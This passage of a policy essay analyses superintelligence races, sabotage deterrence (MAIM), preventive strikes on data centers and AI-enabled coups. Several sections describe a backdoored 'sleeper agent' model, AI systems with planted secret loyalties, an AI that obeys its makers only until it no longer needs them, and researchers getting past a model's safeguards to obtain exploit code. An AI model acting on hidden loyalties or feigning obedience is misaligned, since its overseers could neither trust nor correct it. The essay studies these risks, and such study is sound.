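But a larger prize would speed up only companies that could go faster, and Kokotajlo expects AI companies to go about as fast as they can in any case. The leading ones already behave as if the prize were enormous. For them, the main effect of better security would be a longer lead over foreign rivals. If an American company's lead were three to six months, as DeepSeek estimates, the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example would use up all of it. A nine-month lead would leave the company three months to spare, provided that its American competitors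 did not overtake it during that work.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate the abilities that China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States by distillation, smuggling or espionage. The distinction changes what a slowdown would do. A rival that depended entirely on copying would catch up with the American models and then have nothing left to copy. A rival with strong research of its own could pass them. They give distillation particular attention because it may contribute a great deal and seems comparatively easy to fix.

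Better protection for model weights seems worth having, even though it increases what the winner of the race would gain. It gives a careful leader more time and keeps a dangerous model away from people who could remove its safeguards. The benefit is smaller if the leader spends the extra time racing ahead. Better protection is also more dangerous if a rival government concludes that it can neither build superintelligence in time nor steal it, because sabotage would then be its main remaining way to avoid defeat without going to war.

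## The threat to sabotage a rival's project

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that governments would sabotage rival superintelligence projects, and proposed turning that threat into a system of deterrence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

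### How MAIM is supposed to work

Suppose China learns that an American project is about to hand all its research over to AI. An American promise to use the results peacefully would do little to reassure China, which would also have to worry that the Americans might lose control of the AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that even America's allies would have good reason to worry about this.

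China could respond in stages. It might begin with spying and warnings, then covertly interfere with the project's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally damage the data centers themselves. Each stage would show that China was serious and give the United States a chance to stop before the next.

Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has the weapon instead of retaliating after an attack, as it would under MAD, so it doesn't need forces that could survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They hope only that MAIM will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

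The proposal combines a prediction with a recommendation, and someone could accept the prediction but think the recommendation is a bad idea. The prediction is that states can already sabotage one another's AI projects and will do so if they feel threatened enough. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The recommendation is that governments should make this deterrence more stable by telling one another what would provoke them, allowing inspections, and not fortifying their projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for power.

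In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that a country that wanted MAIM to work would build its data centers far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It would also stop short of level 5 on RAND's security scale, so that rivals could see what it was doing. But spies who can get in to watch or sabotage a model may also be able to steal it. A defender of MAIM, commenting online, accepts this and calls the theft of weights a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between states. That argument is reasonable if the thief is a careful government, but less so if the thief removes the model's safeguards.

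### Why a state might attack although war costs both sides

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that agree on who would win should be able to find a bargain they both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. Each state has private information about its own strength and is tempted to exaggerate that strength, and either state may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies both reasons to superintelligence and thinks the commitment problem is more serious.

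For example, suppose two states are dividing 100 units of whatever they care about. If they fought now, each would expect to get 50 but lose 20 in damage, so war is worth 30 to each. Any peaceful division that gives each more than 30 is better for both.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and one gets close to superintelligence, which will let it take 95 and leave its rival with 5. The rival would rather fight now for 30 than wait for 5. To prevent this, the leader promises to leave it 40. The rival would accept if it believed the promise, but once the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can make it keep its word. Paying the rival in advance would not help either, because the leader could take the payment back. The rival will attack unless the leader can bind itself to leave it at least 30.

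States that break treaties usually lose trade and allies, which gives them some reason to keep their promises. A state with a decisive advantage would not have to care about those losses.

The rival's decision also depends on how likely it thinks such an advantage is. If there is a chance *q* that superintelligence gives the leader a decisive advantage, and the even division continues otherwise, the rival can expect

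5 × *q* + 50 × (1 − *q*)

from waiting. This falls below 30 when *q* is above 44 percent. Delaney thinks a country that was alone in having superintelligence would be more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10 percent. In this example, a government that agreed with Delaney would attack, and one that agreed with the reader would wait.

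Delaney suggests two ways a leading country might bind itself. It could use better lie detectors to show whether its officials meant to honor a treaty, or build an AI that refused to help it overpower other countries. The AI would also have to block attempts to replace it with a more obedient one, and Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits. The rival would need a way to check that the AI had them.

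Sabotage gives the rival an alternative to war. Suppose it costs the rival 5 and has a chance *s* of restoring the even division. It is then worth

50 × *s* + 5 × (1 − *s*) − 5 = 45 × *s*.

If *s* is 80 percent, sabotage is worth 36, which is better than war. If the leader protects its project so well that *s* drops to 50 percent, sabotage is worth only 22.5, and war is better again. This is the best argument for leaving AI projects vulnerable. But it ignores the danger that sabotage might start a war, which many critics consider MAIM's greatest weakness.

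### Delaney's estimate of 25 percent

Delaney has put numbers on the prediction. For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, although Russia might have even more reason for sabotage because it cannot compete in AI. The prediction then requires three things:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent).
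2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent.

The 70 percent reflects China's skill at espionage and Delaney's view that takeoff will probably be slow enough for China to notice. But many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, and China's nuclear weapons might protect it anyway. Delaney thinks the case for an attack is strong but that governments would find it psychologically and institutionally hard to start one. The United States might concede to a threat, since its public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might offer to slow down too. But American hawks could call a concession weak, and officials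 might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

| Change to one of the figures | Result |
|---|---|
| No change | 25 percent |
| China expects to lose its power: 35 percent instead of 70 | 13 percent |
| China expects to lose its power: 90 percent instead of 70 | 32 percent |
| China attacks: 30 percent instead of 60 | 13 percent |
| China attacks: 90 percent instead of 60 | 38 percent |
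| The United States backs down: 30 percent instead of 60 | 13 percent |
| The United States backs down: 90 percent instead of 60 | 38 percent |

Halving any of the figures halves the result, and changing only one of them cannot make MAIM more likely than not. Even if the United States were certain to back down, the result would be 42 percent.

The other 75 percent of cases fall into three groups. In 30 percent China never expects to lose its power, and in 28 percent it expects to but doesn't act effectively. In the remaining 17 percent China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. The result might be nuclear war, or only an American project that continues under constant attack. By Delaney's figures, MAIM leads to this kind of confrontation about twice for every three times it works.

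The figures also affect one another. Suppose the United States publicly commits itself to severe retaliation, and the chance that it backs down falls to 30 percent as a result. If this does not deter China, the chance of a confrontation rises from 17 to 29 percent. The commitment reduces the danger of a confrontation only if it lowers the chance that China attacks from 60 percent to below about 34 percent.

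### Where the red line would be

A nuclear attack is easy to recognize, but AI improves gradually. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney, who both work on AI policy, point out that the United States could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none would seem worth a war. They doubt the prediction but don't take a position on the recommendation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a suitable line, which they would draw at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out research and development entirely by themselves. They add that the line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive the attack would have to be. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which does not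 know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and is more careful because of that uncertainty.

Vague lines seem to work when the forbidden act is unusual, such as blacking out a country's power grid, but AI companies automate research every day. Anthropic has already told investors that it met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, and there is no public sign that any government treated this as a provocation. Fully autonomous research would be a bigger change, but a company could keep a few employees in the process and say it had not crossed the line.

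Speed is also a problem. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so a rival would see it too late to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If it proved too fast, they think states could agree on an earlier line and enforce it with inspections.

The idea of using force to hold such a line is older than MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes an earlier proposal for an international agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. That plan would work only if states could recognize dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone built a smarter-than-human system. The same is true of MAIM, but without an agreement it has no common body to decide when someone has gone too far.

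### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attack would stop a determined country for long. The country could rebuild its data centers, move training elsewhere or spread the work among many sites. A military project might use fortified underground buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take so much time and money that the country would become less competitive. They also think a country that insisted on fortifying its project anyway, and refused to negotiate, would reveal its intentions.

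Better algorithms could cause a more lasting problem. If a project needs 100,000 chips today and new methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, it would need about 11,000 after two years and about 1,200 after four, which would be far easier to hide. These figures are only illustrative, but some decline is likely, so sabotage should become less effective over time. A defender of MAIM replied to Wildeford and Delaney that states that valued stability could agree to keep their computers in a few large places. Such an agreement might bind states that had already decided to cooperate, but it wouldn't stop a state that wanted to cheat.

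A large data center would still be useful after someone discovered better algorithms, because it could run more copies of the AI. A hidden project with 1,200 chips might reach superintelligence but have trouble turning it into power before rivals with far more hardware found the same methods. MAIM therefore seems more useful for preventing a monopoly than for preventing superintelligence, and it offers little protection if a small project loses control of its AI.

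### Whether the threat would deter anyone

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise a simpler difficulty. A country loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack, so it may as well keep going and hope the attack fails.

The earlier example shows how strong this temptation is. If the leader stops, it keeps its 50. If it spends 5 on trying, it gets 95 when it succeeds and 50 when sabotage stops it. Trying is worth

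95 × (1 − *s*) + 50 × *s* − 5 = 90 − 45 × *s*,

which is more than 50 unless sabotage has about an 89 percent chance of success. At 80 percent, trying is worth 54. The saboteur has good reason to attack and the leader has good reason to go on, so the result is repeated sabotage instead of restraint.

The leader would stop only if it stood to lose more than the project itself in an attack. If successful sabotage also did 10 units of other damage, trying would be worth 46 at the same 80 percent, and stopping would be better. But an attack that does so much damage is probably near the top of the ladder, where the danger of war is greatest. Quietly spoiling a training run is safer for the saboteur but less likely to make the leader stop.

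Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even against a rival determined to race. Threats against especially risky methods might lead it to choose safer ones, and protecting itself would take money away from research. They do not believe a state would keep racing at all costs in the face of such a response. Their point about methods is plausible, since a builder has less to lose by choosing a slower method than by stopping. But their reply gives up some of the original hope that states would stop because they knew an attack was coming.

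Fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur before the threat of sabotage deters its rival. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data center would be a more serious provocation. China might prefer the chance of future American domination to the risk of nuclear war now. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack with or without a doctrine, and that an agreed escalation ladder at least gives them options to try before war.

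That is a fair reply to critics who imagine a peaceful race, but a doctrine can also make an attack more acceptable. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say "coercive" better describes the bid for dominance, and they expect opinion to become more tolerant of sabotage as people understand the stakes. If they are right about opinion, a nervous government will find it easier to justify attacking a project that poses no threat.

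### Who believes in superintelligence enough to attack

A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction will not risk a war to prevent it. Wildeford and Delaney think leaders would have to be very confident that the threat is real, since bombing data centers would be an abnormal response to what is now a normal business. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers need little justification to prepare, because their job is to find weaknesses in rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. This makes early preparation and minor sabotage likely, but a president or general secretary would have to approve a serious attack.

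RAND's Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash studied what might persuade a state to launch a preventive attack. The chance of one depends on how large and fast a shift in power leaders expect, whether an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether they think conflict is coming anyway. In a passage Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, they write that states with enough fear of permanent defeat and enough hope of avoiding a general war "might roll the iron dice". If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders will have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

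Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the chance of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits the American talk of preventive war in the 1940s. The leading state may be more dangerous than the frightened followers in step 3, because it is stronger and can see its advantage shrinking.

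American experts have begun to discuss such an attack. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the government run an exercise on how the United States might prevent China from developing AGI, and at what point it would act. Stokes wants the government to consider options that include military strikes on Chinese data centers. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called strikes based on what a data center might do in the future "the height of recklessness". The report also says that AGI would not automatically bring dominance and that it is not the guiding goal in China that it is in Silicon Valley. If so, a preventive strike would risk nuclear war over a technology that China might not be trying very hard to build and that might not make it dominant.

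### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

Data centers have already become targets in one war. In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain. Balents calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of dozens of other sites run by American technology companies. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Guards said in July they had destroyed the hub with cruise missiles.

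More than six months after the first attacks, a site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for finishing repairs, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers permanently lost data. The attacks are good evidence for the physical part of MAIM, because a country much weaker than China disabled expensive data centers for longer than the six months in Delaney's definition.

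Amazon kept going, however, and told customers to move their work to other regions. Wildeford and Delaney would expect a well-prepared AI project to move its work in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because a website is easier to move than a training run that uses tens of thousands of connected chips, but it still suggests that a saboteur would have to hit many sites at about the same time.

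The attacks are poor evidence about motives, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already started and none of these accounts suggests that it was trying to prevent superintelligence. They also don't show how the United States would respond to a similar attack on its own territory by a nuclear-armed state in peacetime. Delaney thinks an attack on American data centers would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. The Iranian case supports this view, since attacks that governments had previously avoided began within a day of the war's start.

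It also weakens the comparison that Hendrycks and Khoja drew in September 2025 between MAIM and the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. Five months later the United States and Iran were at war. The war had other causes too, but Iran is no longer an example of sabotage keeping a conflict small, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

MSN reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a huge planned complex in Abu Dhabi where it was supposed to be the first tenant. The United Arab Emirates is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Owners have ordinary reasons to protect data centers from drones, so a rival could not safely assume that every fortified one is part of a bid for world power.

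### How secrecy invites mistaken attacks

Deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly what the other is doing. A builder that can hide its progress has little reason to fear sabotage, and its rival has to guess how far along it is. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that strategists often assume great powers will have a clear view of a competitor's progress. In the 1940s the CIA misjudged the date of the Soviet bomb by years, and a superintelligence project may be harder to track because it need not end in an explosion that instruments can detect.

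A rival that guesses may attack the wrong project. Suppose an intelligence agency assesses 100 foreign projects, 10 of which are undergoing an intelligence explosion. The agency recognizes 90 percent of those but also raises a false alarm about 20 percent of the others. It will then report 9 real explosions and 18 false ones, so two-thirds of the attacks it recommends will be mistakes. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 2 percent, there will be about 2 mistakes for every 9 correct reports. The agency detects the same number of real explosions in both cases, so openness helps mainly by showing that the other 90 projects are harmless.

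Secrecy also makes it harder to strike a bargain. Rendall and colleagues expect states to disagree about who is stronger because nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. In the earlier example, if each side privately thinks it would get 75 of the 100 units in a war, it will subtract 20 for damage and demand at least 55. No division can give both sides that much, so they may fight even though neither wants a war or expects to lose its independence.

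Covert sabotage can also be misread. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. But a builder that mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing about its rival's red lines. A builder may also blame a rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate for an attack that never happened. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese laboratory's instead, Beijing could easily have taken the intrusion for an American attack.

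An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that when the winner takes everything, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other can. A builder that expected sabotage soon would have the same reason to hurry, and would be tempted to skip safety tests that might reveal its progress.

Openness also has risks. Delaney points out that a country might become more frightened once it learned how far ahead its rival was. *Racing to Ruin*, a mathematical model that Clark (2026) summarizes in *Import AI 468*, describes two companies whose race may end in a disaster that ruins both. The more quickly they can see each other's work, the more each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, a little more openness can therefore prevent an early stop, and only very quick detection restores it. When trust is low, the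 companies always race until the disaster happens. The model does not include sabotage, which could give distrustful rivals another reason to stop, but states using MAIM would face the same temptation to wait for the other to stop first.

### Protecting projects instead of threatening them

Some of MAIM's critics recommend the opposite approach, making AI projects harder to sabotage. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersed, fortified data centers with spare capacity, so that nobody could stop a country's progress by attacking a few sites. Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint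 and reassurance.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive version, in which the United States fortifies its projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. This version is close to step 4 of the argument, and it would confirm China's worst fears because it would leave an American victory possible.

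Whether resilience prevents war depends on what it protects. In the example, fortifying the leader's data centers made sabotage less attractive to the rival and left war as its best choice, because the rival still expected to end up with 5. If the rival could count on keeping 30 or more after losing the race, it would have no reason to attack. Missile submarines that a superintelligence could not find and computer networks that it could not easily break into would reassure a losing country more than better-protected data centers in the winning country, but the leading country would have to want its rivals to have them.

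## A government superintelligence project and the seizure of power at home

In step 5 of the argument, total power goes to whoever controls the superintelligence. In a government project, that might be an elected president, whom some people fear much less than a company's chief executive. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, proposed a government-funded race to AGI. Critics replied that a country that won such a race could still lose its democracy.

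### The Commission's proposal

The Commission made 32 recommendations that year. The top one, according to MeriTalk, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The Commission defined AGI as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is stricter than most definitions and close to superintelligence.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose, because the Commission did not want the government to build the system itself. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had mostly left this to the executive branch. The president's officials would therefore write the terms of those contracts. The proposal did not specify who would give orders to the finished system, which matters most for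 step 5.

Security is the best argument for government involvement, since a government has classified networks, background checks and intelligence agencies. Supporters also prefer democratic command, since voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs OpenAI. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence is dangerous enough to need a proper chain of command, like the one for nuclear weapons.

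The Commission's main concern was the lead over China. Kuiken thought it critical for the United States to be the "first mover", because everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI. Other supporters expect a democracy to use the advantage better than a dictatorship would. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". This argument assumes that China is racing too, which the CNAS report on AGI and the superpowers gives some reason to doubt. It also assumes that the winner would remain a democracy.

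### The Manhattan Trap

A month after the Commission's report, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*, accepting for the sake of argument the two main assumptions behind the case for it. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and act mainly to survive. The case for racing needs both, since a state would otherwise have no reason to hurry or no rival to race against. They argue that if both are true, the race is extremely dangerous.

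The first danger is war, since China might attack the American project. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk:

- China has not noticed the importance of superintelligence, in which case it isn't racing and the United States doesn't need to either.
- The United States hides its progress, which would be very hard with such large data centers and so many people to bribe or blackmail.
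- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, in which case the race is so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

They also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI, in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war with the leading country.

A project that survived this danger could still lose control of its AI. A superintelligence would probably have to improve very suddenly to defeat every army and every other AI system. Katzke and Futerman point out that sudden improvement also leaves the least time to work out how to control the AI. Its makers could hardly expect to overpower a system capable of overpowering China.

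The last danger remains even if the AI obeys. The few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over their own country as over the enemy. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely. They add that even if someone had found a way to make superintelligence compatible with democracy, a system built quickly and in secret would come from an unaccountable process.

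One of their examples shows how much the danger at home could matter. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China builds one, which it considers equally bad. A government that looks only at these figures will build. But suppose there is also a chance *d* that a project that keeps control of its AI ends in a seizure of power at home. If that is just as bad, building goes wrong with a probability of

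0.1 + 0.9 × *d*,

which is more than 20 percent once *d* passes 11 percent. An American who thought a home-grown dictatorship only half as bad would need *d* to be above 22 percent. Neither figure seems far-fetched for a secret project run by a handful of people.

### Why a ruler might race when the country should not

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, both sides get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

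Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10 × *p*, and racing is worth

2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

Holding back is better as long as *p* is more than one in nine. On these numbers, even two very suspicious governments should be able to stop.

The weakness is the value of 2 for winning alone, which is low because the winning country risks war, loss of control and a coup. A leader who expects to be in charge of the superintelligence may value winning alone more highly, because the concentration of power that endangers the country could tempt its ruler. If a president valued it at 12, racing would be worth 1 + 11 × *p*, which is more than 10 × *p* for any value of *p*, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. The model cannot capture this difference between a country and its leader because it treats each state as a single player.

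The argument also applies only to people who hold both assumptions. A government could try to stay generally ahead in AI without racing to superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman say that this was still the dominant view in American politics when they wrote. They show that the most ambitious reason for a Manhattan Project is also the best reason against it, but they do not estimate the probability of any of the dangers.

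### How AI could make a coup easier

Every ruler needs other people to carry out orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners put tanks on the streets of Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, describes how AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup, even in an established democracy.

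The simplest way for a head of state to seize power is to replace the people who could refuse to help. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a head of state could give orders without worrying about mutinies, resignations or leaks. A soldier may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of a trial, but an AI system will refuse only if its training makes it refuse. A president could even make the replacement openly, by saying that the country needed fast, obedient systems to keep up with its enemies.

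The leaders of an AI company don't command an army, but they might be able to sell military robots to the government. Davidson and colleagues imagine robots that pass every security test but have a "secret loyalty" to the people who built them, and later carry out a coup for them. If AI systems do most of the AI research, one disloyal model could train its successors to be disloyal as well.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training can hide behavior in this way. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. In some cases it taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to spot. The model had a simple trigger and no plan to seize power,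 so the experiment shows only that ordinary safety training can leave a deliberately hidden behavior in place.

Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They could use it to gain power gradually until a coup was possible, and their opponents would have no comparable AI to help them notice what was happening. The secrecy in step 4 creates this kind of access. Competing companies are now so close together that exclusive access would not last long, but during an intelligence explosion a short period might be enough.

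Seizing one country should be much easier than dominating the world. China can threaten nuclear retaliation if the United States attacks it, but Congress has no comparable threat to use against a president. The plotters would also start with legal authority, government buildings and access to the country's networks. They would need to be stronger than their own country's institutions for perhaps a few days, and most of those institutions have no weapons. So step 5 could come true at home even if step 1 is false.

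But the first of these routes depends on how far the government has replaced its people with AI. An army that is still mostly human can refuse to take part, however clever the president's AI is. Replacing the soldiers would take years and be hard to hide, so legislators would have time to object if they understood what was happening.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for using advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

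The most natural rule is that an AI system should refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. This would work well against a general who ordered an attack on parliament, but less well in a constitutional crisis, when both sides claim to be acting legally. Anyone able to retrain the model could also remove the rule.

The government may also refuse to accept such rules from a company. In February 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* links the dispute to Anthropic's attempt to insist on safeguards for military uses of its model Claude. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration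 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This is worrying evidence about company rules as a safeguard, because the government punished the company that asked for limits and had another supplier within a day.

Checking a model for secret loyalties requires access to the model and to details of how its maker trained it. An inspector who doesn't know what triggers a loyalty may test the model for months without finding anything. The inspector also needs to be independent of anyone who might have planted the loyalty, which would be difficult in a secret government project where those same people decide who gets a security clearance.

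Buying from several suppliers is the safeguard the American government has come closest to adopting. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to obtain advanced AI from more than one supplier, according to Miller (2026), in *The White House Takes Bold Steps to Strengthen National Security Through AI*. To see how this might help, suppose each supplier independently has a 5 percent chance of having planted a secret loyalty in its AI.

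| Suppliers, each with an equal share | Chance that at least one is disloyal | Chance that most of the systems are disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Three | 14 percent | 0.7 percent |

With three suppliers, a betrayal by at least one is more likely, but a betrayal involving most of the country's military AI is much less likely. The other two-thirds of the systems could resist, unless a third was enough to win in a surprise attack. The benefit shrinks if the suppliers copy from one another, because they might copy a hidden flaw along with the ability. More importantly, having several suppliers protects the president from a disloyal company but does not protect the country from the president, who commands all three systems.

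Sharing the best AI with legislators, courts and outside experts would deal with that problem more directly, because a president's opponents would then have capable AI of their own. But every new user is another person a foreign spy could approach, so the wider access needed to protect against a coup would weaken the security that justifies a government project.

### A builder who cannot control the system

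There is a quite different reason to doubt step 5. If the builder cannot control the superintelligence, the builder gains no power from it.

A strong objection to the claim that the first builder would have total power is that the system might not obey. If a project had a 50 percent chance of a monopoly and, given a monopoly, a 60 percent chance of keeping control of the system, it would have only a 30 percent chance of total power. There would also be a 20 percent chance that it gained a monopoly but lost control, and then nobody could stop the AI.

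The risk of losing control of the AI is a weaker reason to expect restraint, because a leader who is confident of keeping control will race even if that confidence is mistaken. An AI secretly pursuing its own goals would also have reason to obey for as long as it needed its makers' help, so for some months the project might look like the first stage of a human dictatorship, until the AI stopped obeying.

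A coup would probably also make loss of control over the AI more likely. The plotters could not let many people supervise the AI, because those people might object or tell a journalist. They would also have to give the AI much more freedom to act, since it would be replacing the human supporters they lacked. If the AI then turned against them, they would already have helped it defeat everyone who might have stopped it.

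Even solving the control problem would not remove the danger of a coup, because an AI that does whatever its operator wants would also help its operator seize power. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that outrank its operators' instructions. But a system that can disobey its operators might do so for bad reasons, and it could be hard to correct afterward. Nobody has shown how to build an AI that reliably refuses to obey a tyrant but still accepts correction from a legitimate government, and a race would leave little time to work out how.

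### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Events in 2026 gave some evidence about whether a state would let a company keep a very powerful AI system to itself. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary process in which developers would give the government access to their strongest models. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", but the final order contains a clause against mandatory licensing. Ten days after the signing, the government forced two models off the market.

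Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organizations for defending computer networks. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a license before any foreign national could use either model. It applied even inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

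The government was worried because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify some flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order to Anthropic could not restrict. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the problem, but it also says that the Commerce Department's own testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

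On June 26 the government let a small group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Both models were back on July 1, after 19 days. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power.

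OpenAI yielded to the government without being ordered to, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

The legal basis was narrow for such a large step. According to Just Security, Lutnick most likely used a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department send a company a private letter requiring a license for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to stop shipments of chip-making equipment to China, but never to cut off every foreigner's access to a product. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies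 had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

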